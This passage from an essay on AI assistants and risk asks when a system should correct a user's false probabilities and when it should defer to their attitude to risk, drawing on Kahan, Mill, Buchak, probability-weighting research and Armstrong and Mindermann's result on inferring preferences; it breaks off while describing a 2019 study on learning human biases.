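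Kahan's *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* contrasts the cultural evaluator with two other pictures of how people think. A rational weigher balances costs and benefits correctly. An irrational weigher, which Kahan finds in Sunstein's work, gets the balance wrong because emotion replaces calculation. A cultural evaluator often asks whether society would honour or insult their values by condemning an activity, rather than weighing its costs, and their emotions help them answer. Kahan draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's view that emotions are judgements of value. On this view, fear is a fitting response when something a person values is under threat, as grief is when someone they valued has died.

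If that is right, experts who overrule a public fear may be taking sides in a dispute about values while claiming only to correct factual errors. Sunstein wanted regulators to rely on cost-benefit analysis, which puts a price on a rule's effects and compares the total costs with the total benefits. Kahan and colleagues object that this method "systematically detaches law from popular understandings of the ideal society".

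Christiansen and Hallsson describe two ways in which value choices can go unnoticed. First, analysts often survey people about what they would pay to reduce a risk. Some respondents give no answer or name an absurd sum, which suggests that they object to pricing such things, and analysts typically discard these responses. Second, scientists may only be able to narrow a risk to a range, such as a yearly chance of death from pesticides between 1 in 2 million and 1 in 1 million. Scientific expertise does not determine which end of the range to act on. An AI system that quotes one figure from such a range makes that choice for the user, probably without the user noticing.

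Kahan and colleagues admit that the best defence of Sunstein's programme might be that it keeps the values out of sight, which protects the law from a divisive fight over whose way of life the state endorses. They would still prefer rational procedures that give the public a say and respect different outlooks.

Sunstein replied in *Misfearing* (2006) that cultural influence on belief is a form of bounded rationality, the limits on thinking that lead people into error. People pick up beliefs from others who share their outlook, and their moral commitments bias which factual claims they accept. Such beliefs can be false, and he saw no reason for a government to act on them. Kahan and Slovic answered in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (2006) that a genuine commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing the public's perceptions as bounded rationality.

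A later experiment by Kahan and other colleagues, which Christiansen and Hallsson describe, gives each side some support. Participants read a table of results from an invented study and had to work out which conclusion the results supported. In one version the study tested a skin cream, and the table showed how many people's rashes had improved or worsened with and without it. Fewer than half answered correctly, and those who were better with numbers did so more often, whatever their politics.

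In another version, the table compared crime in cities with and without a new gun-control law. When the figures showed that the law had reduced crime, liberals tended to read them correctly, and liberals who were good with numbers were right far more often. Conservatives mostly got the answer wrong, and being good with numbers didn't help them. When the figures showed that crime had increased, the pattern reversed, except that being good with numbers helped liberals very slightly.

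The participants' values clearly affected how they read the table, as Kahan's model predicts. The result also gives less reason to expect that people would agree with experts if they thought harder, because on politically charged questions the best reasoners may be the most divided. But the table had a right answer and many people missed it, which supports Sunstein's view that values can lead people into errors of fact.

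Both sides accept that group loyalties influence what experts and the public believe about danger, and that the law should respect people's values. They disagree about whether a false belief deserves respect because it comes from a person's values. Christiansen and Hallsson think it mostly does not, which seems right. Someone who values self-reliance is an authority on how much freedom matters to them, but not on whether a gun law reduced crime.

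They also treat politically divided risks as important exceptions. Research from 2015 found no political division in the United States over food colourings or mobile-phone radiation, and people who knew more science were more likely to agree with scientists about both. An assistant that assumed every worry reflected a hidden worldview would therefore often be wrong.

### Authority over one's own risks

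Slovic and Kahan both look for something sensible behind a fear, but John Stuart Mill's argument in *On Liberty* (1859) applies even to fears that are not sensible. Mill held that society may use force against people to prevent harm to others, but not merely for their own good. He thought people usually know their own circumstances better than any official does and care more about how their lives go. He also thought choosing how to live is part of living well. A choice can therefore deserve protection even if a wiser adviser would have chosen better.

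Errors of fact are a hard test for this argument against paternalism, because people who act on a false belief may not get what they meant to choose. Mill considers someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time for a warning, a bystander may pull them back, since they want to cross the river, not fall into it. But if the bridge may well hold, Mill says the bystander should warn them of the danger and let them decide whether crossing is worth the risk.

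Suppose someone hears a warning and doesn't believe it. Some philosophers defend soft paternalism, which permits interference with choices that are not really voluntary, and they might say that the person's ignorance still makes the choice involuntary. But many foolish choices rest on a doubtful belief about the facts. If a false belief were always enough to justify force, Mill's principle would rule out little interference. A more defensible limit is that ignorance justifies interference only until the person has had a fair chance to learn the facts. Medicine in many countries already works roughly like this. A doctor must explain the danger of going without treatment, but a competent adult may still refuse treatment, even if refusing is likely to kill them.

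The $84 insurance policy is an easier case because much less is at stake. A buyer who has been told that the chance of loss is 1 in 1,000 but still insists it is 1 in 119 will lose an average of $74 a year by buying the policy. The money is the buyer's, and the assistant has done its duty by stating the 1 in 1,000 figure.

Mill's argument does not cover risks that people impose on others. A driver who sincerely believes that three drinks do not affect their driving still has no right to have a car obey them. The same limit applies to the user in Thoma's lane-changing case, whose caution puts a pedestrian at greater risk. If the insurance buyer's children depend on the savings, the choice affects them too, although most societies give parents considerable freedom in such decisions.

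Many of the dangers that Sunstein and Kahan argue about, such as pollution and nuclear waste, affect whole populations, so each person's right to make decisions about their own life can't settle how to handle them. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg regards the choice between following experts and following the public as a question of democracy. Citizens who dislike a government's decisions about risk can argue their case and perhaps win the power to change them, as they can on any other subject. He also thinks that researchers have exaggerated the difference between how experts and lay people perceive risk, and he doubts that public fears explain most of the huge inconsistencies in what governments spend on safety.

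The gap between experts and the public is wide on some questions. Christiansen and Hallsson cite a 2015 Pew Research Center report in which 88% of scientists, but only 37% of American adults, considered genetically modified food safe to eat. But Sjöberg's argument from democracy doesn't depend on the size of the gap. If citizens have the right to decide, they have it even when most of them are mistaken, within the limits that protect minorities.

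This argument gives little support to an individual user who wants an AI system to impose a risk on the neighbours, because one user's order does not have the authority of a vote. It is stronger against AI makers that want to settle such questions themselves, because users who dislike a company's policy on risk can complain or change products but can't vote the company out.

### What an AI system should do with a fear

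Suppose a user asks a travel assistant to book a hire car for a 300-mile journey because flying frightens them. They explain that they know flying is safer but cannot bear having no control in the air. Slovic's argument applies to this user. The assistant should book the car, because it has learned something about the user's values and has no factual error to correct.

Now suppose the user says that driving is safer. Neither Slovic's argument nor Kahan's gives the assistant a reason to accept this, and the assistant should give the user the comparison. If the user rejects the figures and still wants the car, Mill's argument supports booking it. Other road users will bear a little of the extra danger, but the law already allows people to impose that much danger on each other by driving. Mill's argument would not support disabling the car's automatic brakes for a user who wrongly believed that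 they caused accidents, since the brakes also protect pedestrians.

Mill's argument gives developers much less reason to build raters' mistakes into a model. A rater who overestimates the danger of flying is entitled not to fly, but this does not give the rater authority over the advice other people receive. Ratings can still be useful evidence of what people value if developers can separate the values from the errors.

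Christiansen and Hallsson suggest that governments could make this separation by following the preferences people would have if their factual beliefs were true. They acknowledge that it is much easier to know that people would give up their present preference than to know what they would want instead. The only sure method would be to convince every citizen of the facts and ask again, which no government can do. An assistant with one user can come much closer by giving the estimate and asking whether it changes the order. But the user may not believe the estimate, just as many participants misread the gun-control table. The assistant then still won't know what the user would want if they believed it, and would need Mill's argument to justify carrying out the order.

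## The case for correcting beliefs but not attitudes to risk

The middle position between correcting people and deferring to them is that an AI system should act on the best available probabilities, but on the person's own values and attitude to risk. The two can be separated because a person can accept the system's estimate of how likely a loss is and still decide how much caution it calls for. For example, the system would correct an insurance buyer who mistakes a 1-in-1,000 chance for a 1-in-119 chance, but not one who has the figure right and minds the risk more than most people do.

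Values and probabilities don't determine what a person should do, so this scheme has to treat attitudes to risk separately. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two diners, Nate and Kate, who both think a fashionable restaurant is more than twice as good as a mediocre one. They also agree that they have about a 50% chance of getting a table at the first and are certain of one at the second. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant, while Kate chooses the mediocre one. Neither is wrong about the food or the odds, so an assistant that knew only their values and probability estimates could not tell which restaurant to book for each of them.

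### Facts from the machine, preferences from the person

In *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples*, the engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell (2025) bases a proposal for AI design on this division. She argues that information should be neutral but that decisions never are. Somebody can usually check whether a system's facts are right, but there is no "right" risk attitude to check a decision against. She concludes that designers should identify both the user's risk attitude and the one built into the system, then adjust the system to match the user. Bundorf and Polyakova (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making in Healthcare*, start from a similar split between how likely each outcome of a treatment is and how much the patient values it.

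Paté-Cornell assumes that the system chooses by expected utility, which is expected value with each sum of money replaced by its utility, a number for how much the outcome matters to the person. Her measure of risk attitude is −U″/U′, where U is the curve that relates money to utility, U′ is its slope and U″ is the rate at which the slope changes. If the curve is a straight line, the measure is zero and the person is risk neutral. The more sharply the curve flattens as a person gets richer, the more cautious they are.

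In Paté-Cornell's medical example, a patient's mammogram and needle biopsy were both negative, but the image was still slightly unclear, and an AI system recommended a surgical test. The patient declined because she was less risk-averse than the system, worried about infection and a painful recovery, and knew her own and her family's medical history. A second medical opinion supported her. Twenty-five years later she was free of cancer, and Paté-Cornell says the decision turned out to be right. That outcome is weak evidence that the decision was sound, since most people who refuse a test for an unlikely cancer turn out not to have had it. The patient's disagreement was partly about the facts, not only her attitude to risk, and she had information that a system working from population figures lacked. The best estimate of the probability may therefore have to draw on what the person knows,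 as well as on the system's data.

The other examples concern who sets the attitude to risk and when. A yacht skipper can set an onboard AI's level of risk before a race, then want a different one when a rival sails unexpectedly well. A military commander may prefer to hold back after an attack to allow time for diplomacy, so Paté-Cornell wants commanders to be able to stop autonomous drones from retaliating immediately. She also imagines a self-driving car with a knob that lets passengers set their own risk aversion, and notes the liability problem if the car crashes on a daring setting. The knob would also set the risk to pedestrians, which is a moral problem. The middle position is most convincing when the system adopts the attitude of the person who bears the loss.

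### The policy at $50

Suppose the insurer in the $84 example cuts its price to $50 and the buyer still wants the policy. The assistant's response should depend on the buyer's reason for wanting it.

If the buyer wrongly believes that the chance of losing the $10,000 is 0.0084, the assistant should tell them that it is 0.001. A risk-neutral buyer would then see an expected loss of $10 and decline. The assistant has changed a belief, but the buyer has still decided according to their own values.

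The buyer may instead have the right figure but be so short of money that losing $10,000 would hurt them as much as losing $84,000 would hurt somebody else. The policy is then worth 0.001 × $84,000, or $84, to them, and the assistant should buy it. This is a demanding condition. In one common textbook model, each doubling of a person's savings adds the same amount of utility. Under that model, somebody with $20,000 in savings would pay at most about $14 for the policy, and a buyer would pay $50 only if the loss would leave them with around $70 or less. Some people do have that little money, and for some of them the loss would also mean eviction or an untreated illness, but an assistant that can see a healthy bank balance has reason to doubt this explanation.

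The middle position has difficulty with a buyer who could absorb the loss and knows that the chance is 1 in 1,000, but still gives it a weight of 0.0084, as in Tversky and Kahneman's formula. Telling them the probability won't help, because they already know it. Paté-Cornell's framework doesn't accommodate this buyer either, since it multiplies each utility by its unadjusted probability. The assistant should correct for the extra weight and decline the policy if the weight is an error, but buy the policy if it is part of the buyer's attitude to risk. The middle position needs a further argument to determine which it is.

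### Caution as a rational attitude

In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2017) argues that a person who weights probabilities can be perfectly rational. In her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, a decision depends on utilities, probabilities and a separate risk function, which expresses how much a person cares about benefits they will get only if things go well.

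She illustrates it with someone choosing between a dull, stable job, with a utility of 4, and a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (7). Its expected utility is 4.01, so by the orthodox theory the person should take it. Buchak describes the same gamble as a series of improvements on the worst outcome. The person is certain of at least 1, has an 80% chance of getting at least 3 more, a 30% chance of at least another 2, and a 1% chance of another 1. Her formula applies r to each of those chances:

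r(1) × 1 + r(0.8) × 3 + r(0.3) × 2 + r(0.01) × 1

If r leaves probabilities unchanged, the total is again 4.01, so expected utility is a special case of the theory. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², which shrinks unlikely benefits more than likely ones. The start-up then scores 1 + 1.92 + 0.18 + 0.0001, or about 3.10, and the stable job scores higher. This person believes the same odds as everyone else but gives more weight to how badly things could go.

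The best-known evidence for such a theory comes from a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s. In the version that Clatterbuck and colleagues use, people choose between bets A and B, then between C and D. The scores below assume utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million.

| Bet | Prizes | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
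| A | $1 million for certain | 1 | 1 |
| B | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% of $5 million, 1% of nothing | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| C | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| D | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Bet B's risk-weighted score is 0.99² × 1 for the chance of winning at least $1 million, plus 0.1² × 1 for the chance of raising that to $5 million. Bet D scores 0.1² × 2.

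Most people choose A and D, which also have the higher risk-weighted scores. The gamble on $5 million has the higher expected utility in both pairs, and no other choice of utilities would favor both A and D. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, preferring A to B means that 0.11 times the utility of $1 million exceeds 0.10 times the utility of $5 million, while preferring D to C means the reverse. Buchak thinks people who choose A and D have consistent values and reason consistently about how to achieve them. They care about having a guarantee, which only the first pair offers.

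Defenders of expected utility reply that the guarantee seems to matter only because of how the bets are presented. The statistician Leonard Savage, who set out axioms for the theory, at first chose A and D himself, as most people do, in a version of the problem with prizes half the size. He then imagined settling all four bets by drawing one of a hundred numbered tickets. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so they can't be a reason to prefer either bet in a pair. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C, and B to D. Anybody who takes A should therefore take C. Savage switched from D to C and said that he had corrected an error. Most people never make the switch, but Ahmed points out in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that this may be irrelevant, because a theory of how people ought to choose doesn't have to describe how they do.

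Another objection is that people who weigh risk as Buchak describes will pay fees for nothing. Suppose someone with r(p) = p² holds bet B and pays a small fee to exchange it for A. The organiser then announces whether the drawn ticket is one of the first eleven. If it isn't, A and B both pay $1 million, so the fee was wasted. If it is, B is now a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. That scores 2 × (10/11)², or 1.65, against 1 for the certain million, so the person pays a second fee to swap back. Either way they end up with what B would have paid, minus fees. But someone who foresaw the second swap would refuse the first, and an AI agent trading for a user could look ahead in this way more reliably than the user. Buchak's *Replies to Commentators* (2017) answers critics on both the Allais choices and this kind of guaranteed loss.

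A more conciliatory response, mentioned in the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Risk and Rationality*, is to describe the outcomes more fully. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million feels worse than winning nothing in a lottery with a low chance of winning. If the utilities include this regret, A and D can both be right under the orthodox theory. The insurance buyer might likewise say that the $50 pays for a year without worry as well as the cover.

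Buchak's theory offers only limited support for buying the $50 policy. Suppose that each dollar matters equally to the buyer and that r(p) = p². Going uninsured then scores −$10,000 + 0.999² × $10,000, or about −$20. This buyer would pay twice the expected loss for insurance but would refuse the policy at $50. To accept it, they would need something close to r(p) = p⁵, and would then give only about $3 for a coin toss that paid $100 on heads. Few people are that cautious, so a general dislike of risk probably doesn't explain most orders for the policy.

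The price also depends on which of the buyer's other uncertainties the assistant includes in the calculation. Suppose the buyer with r(p) = p² also has an even chance of inheriting $100,000. If the assistant evaluates both uncertainties together, the most the buyer should pay for the policy falls from $20 to $15. As the assistant includes more large uncertainties, this figure approaches $10, and the extra caution about this loss disappears.

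Buchak's formula does allow other risk functions, since it only requires that r start at 0, end at 1 and never fall. A curve that exaggerates only the rarest outcomes, like the one Tversky and Kahneman measured, can meet those conditions. But if such curves count, the formula could represent almost any overweighting as an attitude, and a designer who relied on it alone would never find an error. Her case gets its force from the claim that cautious people have a consistent aim that they would defend. An assistant can reasonably treat the extra weight as an attitude when the buyer shows similar caution elsewhere and can explain the purpose of that caution.

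### Probability weighting as noise

An explanation from cognitive science suggests error instead. In *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025) propose that the brain stores a probability as a noisy signal. When a person needs the probability, the brain combines the signal with its expectations about which probabilities are common, and chooses the estimate with the smallest average squared error.

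A simplified example shows how sensible guessing can produce a bias. Suppose someone can't tell a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance and encounters both equally often. Their best single guess is 0.55%, which is right on average but more than five times too high whenever the true figure is 0.1%.

In the full model, people distinguish probabilities most precisely near 0 and 1 and less precisely towards the middle. A signal from a small probability is therefore compatible with a wider range of values above it than below it, so the best estimate is too high. Near certainty, the best estimate is too low for the same reason. Together these errors produce the familiar probability weighting curve.

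Tong and colleagues tested the model on earlier data from 86 people who had judged what percentage of the dots in a picture were a given colour. They estimated how finely people distinguished percentages across the scale, without assuming a pattern in advance, and found that people did so most finely near 0% and 100%, as the model predicted. The model predicted the answers better than rival accounts, and also did well on data about lottery prices and risky choices. In a new experiment, most of the pictures came from two separate ranges of percentages. People's expectations shifted to match these ranges, but their sensitivity was still greatest near the ends of the scale.

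The dot task is the most relevant evidence for an assistant. People misjudge the percentage of dots that are a given colour in much the same way as they distort the odds of a gamble, even though every picture has a right answer and attitudes to risk play no part. If one process causes both distortions, the insurance buyer who gives 0.001 a weight of 0.0084 is misperceiving a quantity, even though they can repeat the number. People don't usually stand by a guess at a table's length after measuring it, and the buyer may have no more reason to stand by the inflated chance.

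"Optimal" here means that the estimate is the best a noisy system can manage on average. An assistant that can multiply 0.001 by $10,000 exactly doesn't share that limitation, so the word alone is no reason to follow the resulting choice. The noise account doesn't prove that the assistant should overrule the buyer, either. Even if noise fits the laboratory data well, fear, regret and a wish for security may add to the weighting in a real insurance decision. And we can't tell from where a preference came from whether the person would keep it after learning the explanation. The assistant could find out by doing the calculation for the buyer and asking again.

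### Is there a true preference underneath?

Economists who want to correct such choices often assume that the person has consistent preferences that psychological errors have distorted. They try to work out what the person would have chosen without the errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this preference purification in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* and deny that it uncovers anything real.

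One of their targets is a method by Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient has previously given inconsistent answers to a survey about hypothetical medical gambles. The doctor fits a model like Tversky and Kahneman's to the answers, including its probability weighting and its extra weight for losses. The doctor then resets both features to the neutral levels that expected utility requires, keeps the patient's other values, and chooses the treatment that ranks highest under the corrected model. An assistant could do the same for the insurance buyer by setting the weight on the loss back from 0.0084 to 0.001 and declining the policy at $50.

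Infante and colleagues ask where exactly the error was. Somebody who has just read that an outcome has a 1% chance will repeat that figure if asked. They chose by some method other than calculating expected utility, and the economist's model shows only that they chose *as if* they held a false belief. One answer, from the noise account, is that a person might repeat a number correctly and still have a blurred sense of its size. But even without the noise, the person might not have a definite preference.

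To show why, they describe a cafeteria customer, Joe, who picks whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, memory, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows everything about the health benefits of fruit and the pleasures of cake, but may still find no reason to rank one above the other. If so, he would make no mistake by taking whichever was in front, and Joe has no hidden preference for a well-meaning cafeteria manager to discover.

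Experiments find the same difficulty with prices. Students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug wanted $7.12 to give it up. The difference looks irrational, but it does not identify the true value. Savage could also have restored consistency by keeping bet D and giving up A. He decided by asking himself a third question, whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million, and found that he would not. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with his trusting that answer, but they see no reason to think it was the only correct way to resolve the conflict.

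Lukas Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification without supposing that each person has a perfectly rational agent inside them. He appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how they reason. This answers the objection about psychology, but several different changes could make the same attitudes fit together, and the assistant would have to pick one.

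Infante and colleagues' objection is strong against an assistant that silently rewrites its user's probability weighting and then claims to know what the user really wants, but much weaker against one that corrects factual errors. They accept that a household has made a mistake if it buys identical electricity on a more expensive tariff, because prices rank the options objectively. The true chance of losing $10,000 is equally independent of the buyer's opinion, so a buyer who thinks it is 0.0084 is wrong in the same way.

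They would also let the doctor use the corrected model as a convenient simplification when a decision can't wait, as long as nobody presents its output as the patient's hidden wishes. An assistant with a conscious user has less justification for this shortcut. They add that people who know their choices vary with circumstances may still want those who act for them to respect those choices.

### When fear survives the facts

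In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) offer a way to respect choices without guessing at what lies behind them. They treat one option as better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. When choices conflict because of something that shouldn't matter, such as how the options were presented or which was the default, the economist accepts that the evidence is ambiguous. Bernheim and Rangel do let the economist exclude some evidence, such as choices made in situations that confuse or manipulate the person.

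Under a natural version of this rule, an assistant would discount a choice only when it can show that the user misunderstood something. If a buyer placed an order because they wrongly thought the chance was 1 in 119, the assistant would not count that order. It would give them the right figure and go by their next answer.

Now suppose that the buyer stays frightened even though they can state the chance of a loss, know that the expected loss is $10, and could survive losing the $10,000. They still want the policy at $50. The assistant can't identify any misunderstanding, so under this rule it should buy the policy. Under purification, it would decline, because the buyer's choice still departs from expected utility. The rule based on misunderstanding seems better here, because the money and the risk both belong to the buyer and the policy may relieve their fear.

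Some frightened people's choices will change with how the policy is described. The assistant might accurately describe it as protection against losing $10,000, as a policy that will pay nothing this year to 999 customers in 1,000, or, at $50 a year, as $1,000 over twenty years to cover a risk with about a 2% chance of happening in that time. Suppose the buyer accepts a price of $20 under every description, refuses $100 under every description, and at $50 decides according to whichever description they heard last. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion then supports buying at $20 and declining at $100, but gives no answer at $50. Inferring a purified preference would give one, but would go beyond what the buyer's choices reveal. If the assistant has to act, it can show the buyer all three descriptions and then follow their latest order, which at least leaves the decision with them.

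Fear could be a reason to discount a choice. Infante and colleagues, summarising Bernheim and Rangel's approach, say that a choice is suspect if the circumstances impaired the person's ability to attend to information or process it. Panic can do that, so a user who orders ten insurance policies within minutes of seeing a neighbour's house burn down may not have taken in any of the figures, even if the assistant displayed them. But if the assistant treated fear as an impairment whenever it led to an expensive choice, it would again be overruling people for having the wrong attitude to risk. It needs evidence apart from the choice, such as a user who can't say what the policy covers.

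Waiting until the user is calm would often help, but it doesn't show that the calm choice is the true one. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a person who prefers one option in advance and another when the moment comes. Some would trust the earlier choice because the person made it away from temptation, while others would trust the later one because only then could the person appreciate what was at stake. We can't tell which to trust from the choices alone. A flood-plain resident who wants insurance during a storm and cancels it in the spring presents the same problem, since they may have forgotten during the dry months what a flood is like. When waiting has little downside, the assistant can suggest a cooling-off period. If the frightened buyer comes back a week later, still understands the odds and still wants the policy, the assistant should buy it.

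## Can a machine tell a false belief from a preference?

To correct a person's beliefs but leave their attitude to risk alone, an assistant has to know which of the two produced an order. Three explanations fit the $84 insurance payment equally well, though they may call for different responses. The buyer may overestimate the chance of the loss, know the chance but overweight it, or mind the loss 8.4 times as much as most people would.

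Watching the buyer renew the policy for thirty years would not help, because every renewal fits all three explanations as well as the first purchase did. The assistant would learn more from other kinds of choice, but without further assumptions, even a complete record of somebody's behaviour would not let a machine work out what they want and where they go wrong.

### Any behaviour fits any goal

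The proof is in Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into two parts. The reward function, R, gives a score to every action in every situation and represents what the person wants. The planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour, and it contains all the person's errors, including false beliefs and probability weighting. Together they produce the policy, π, which is what the person would do in every situation:

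p(R) = π

The machine has to infer p and R from π. Armstrong and Mindermann give it an unrealistic advantage by assuming it already has all of π, so it can predict every choice the person will ever make and would learn nothing more by watching.

The first step is to pair any goal, such as losing as much money as possible, with a planner that ignores the goal and always outputs π, the person's observed behaviour. The pair predicts that behaviour perfectly whatever the goal, so behaviour alone cannot rule any goal out.

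A planner that ignores the person's goals looks contrived, and scientists usually deal with contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Their argument then has three steps:

1. A program that contains any fitting pair can produce π by applying p to R, which takes one short instruction. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than π itself.
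2. Given π, a programmer can build certain absurd pairs by adding a few lines, so these pairs are about as simple as a fitting pair can be.
3. A sensible pair, one that matches human judgement about what the person wants and where they err, needs a lot of information that π does not contain. It is therefore longer than the absurd ones.

Applied to the insurance buyer, the absurd pairs are these:

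- The buyer wants nothing and buys insurance as a reflex. R is zero everywhere, and the planner outputs π regardless.
- The buyer is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do. R is 1 for each action they would take and 0 for every other.
- The buyer is perfectly irrational and always does the thing they least want to do.

Treating the buyer as perfectly rational is an extreme form of deference, because it assumes that whatever the person does is what they wanted. An assistant that settled on this explanation would never find a mistake, even when someone stepped onto a rotten bridge.

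The third step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. They argue that a sensible account must record how strong each bias is in each setting and explain, for instance, why an irrelevant number seems to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are errors. Slovic and Tversky's participants gave different answers about what was rational in the Allais choices, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

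But the result does not depend entirely on the conjecture. If we reverse both halves of whichever sensible pair is correct, we get a buyer who wants to be poor and in danger but plans so badly that they reliably end up solvent and insured. Reversing the signs adds almost nothing to the program, so this pair is about as simple as the correct one. We therefore can't determine even whether the buyer wants to keep the $10,000 or lose it by choosing the simpler pair.

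Inventing a programming language in which the sensible pair is a single character technically avoids the problem, but it builds the answer into the language. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann think the machine needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly reasonable behaviour. It can't learn these from observation. People evidently share many of them, because they often agree about what somebody else was trying to do.

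A poker example in the paper's appendix shows that the same action can serve opposite goals, depending on what the person believes. Alice has a full house, and only one unlikely hand would beat her. Bob has been betting very confidently. She can fold, or call and compare cards, and she calls. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob probably doesn't have the winning hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his manner that he does have it. An onlooker could probably tell which goal she has by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that reading her behaviour this way already involves many assumptions about her.

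So the theorem rules out a machine that learns people's preferences without any assumptions about them. It leaves open how well a machine could do with modest assumptions, and economists have tried this with real insurance customers.

### What insurance records can separate

A deductible is the part of a claim that the customer pays before the insurer pays the rest. A lower deductible costs more each year, so choosing one is a small bet on the chance of making a claim. In *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013) studied the deductibles chosen by 4,170 American households that had first bought car and home insurance from the same company in the same year, 2005 or 2006. Each household chose three deductibles, one each for car collisions, other damage to the car, and damage to the home.

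The company's records contained the exact menu of prices that each household saw, but not the household's chance of making a claim. Barseghyan and colleagues estimated that chance from more than a million yearly records for each type of insurance. The average estimates were 6.9% for collisions, 2.1% for other car damage and 8.4% for the home.

The menus had more than two options, which makes it possible to distinguish a strong dislike of large losses from a distorted probability. Suppose a household has a 5% chance of a claim and would pay $55 to cut its deductible from $1,000 to $500. The expected saving is only $25, and either explanation could account for the difference. If the household acts as though the chance were 11%, it will pay half as much, $27.50, for a further cut from $500 to $250. If it uses the right probability but finds each extra dollar of loss more painful than the last,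 it will pay less than half, about $20 by a rough calculation, because the losses that remain are smaller.

Barseghyan and colleagues fitted a model with both features to all the choices, without assuming a shape for the distortion. When they treated all households as having the same preferences, they found that households acted as if a 2% chance of a claim were 8%, a 5% chance 11%, and a 10% chance 16%. Tversky and Kahneman's formula with g at 0.69 gives 6%, 11% and 17%. The resemblance is striking for data from real purchases, although Barseghyan and colleagues conclude that their full estimate does not fit that family of formulas. The distortion generally affected choices more than ordinary risk aversion did, and the average pattern was much the same when the model allowed preferences to differ between households.

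These estimates depend on other assumptions, including that households consider each deductible separately and ignore the possibility of two claims in a year. The more serious limit is that nobody told the households their chance of a claim. A household that treats 2% as 8% may know the true figure and overweight it, or may believe that it makes claims four times as often as it does. Barseghyan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish the two from their data. An assistant with a complete record of its user's insurance choices could tell the buyer with an unusual dislike of the loss from the other two, but it couldn't tell the buyer who has the probability wrong from the buyer who overweights it.

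In a companion paper, *Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013) proposed a way to separate probability weighting from false beliefs. It requires choices with more than two possible outcomes, ranked differently from one choice to another. In the standard theory of probability weighting, the weight a person gives an outcome depends on its rank, whereas a false belief about floods stays the same wherever floods rank. If a new option makes fire the worst outcome instead of flood, a household that overweights bad outcomes should shift its extra caution to fire, but one that only overestimates the chance of a flood should not. Barseghyan and colleagues illustrated the method with simulated data. Starc, Ericson and colleagues (2016), in *Inferring Risk Perceptions and Preferences using Choice from Insurance Menus*, also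 aimed to separate risk from preferences using only people's choices, without assuming that their beliefs are accurate.

### Assuming the bias or learning it

Computer scientists have mostly approached the problem by supplying the missing assumptions. In the best-known attempts, which date from 2015 to 2021, before today's AI assistants, they tested programs on choices made by simulated characters.

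The most direct method is to specify in advance which mistakes a person might make. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allowed for false beliefs and temptation, the tendency to abandon a plan when a quick reward is near. They gave their program the route a character took around a small map with two doughnut shops, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. The program calculated how well each combination of preferences, beliefs and susceptibility to temptation explained the route.

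In one example, the character takes a longer route to the café, passing near the noodle shop, which is closed. The character may be avoiding the doughnut shop because it is tempting, or may have set out for noodles, falsely believing the noodle shop was open. The program gave both explanations some probability. When Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain the same route, the three most common kinds of explanation were also the program's top three.

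In another test, the character chose doughnuts on two days out of three. The program gave a 59% probability that the character actually preferred the café, because one detour suggested an effort to resist temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three days, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of seven points, which is far from a consensus. The test could only compare the program with human opinion, because an invented character has no true preference to check. The program matched people's assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann say a machine would need to do, but it did so with errors its designers had thought of beforehand.

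A designer who doesn't know which errors to expect could try to learn them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using a simulated character that moved around random grids. Each grid had seven squares that carried rewards or penalties, and a move could go wrong and send the character sideways. A neural network first learned how the character planned from 7,000 tasks in which the network was given the character's goal, so any odd behaviour had to come from the character's planning. The network then used what it had learned to infer the goals in 1,000 new tasks.

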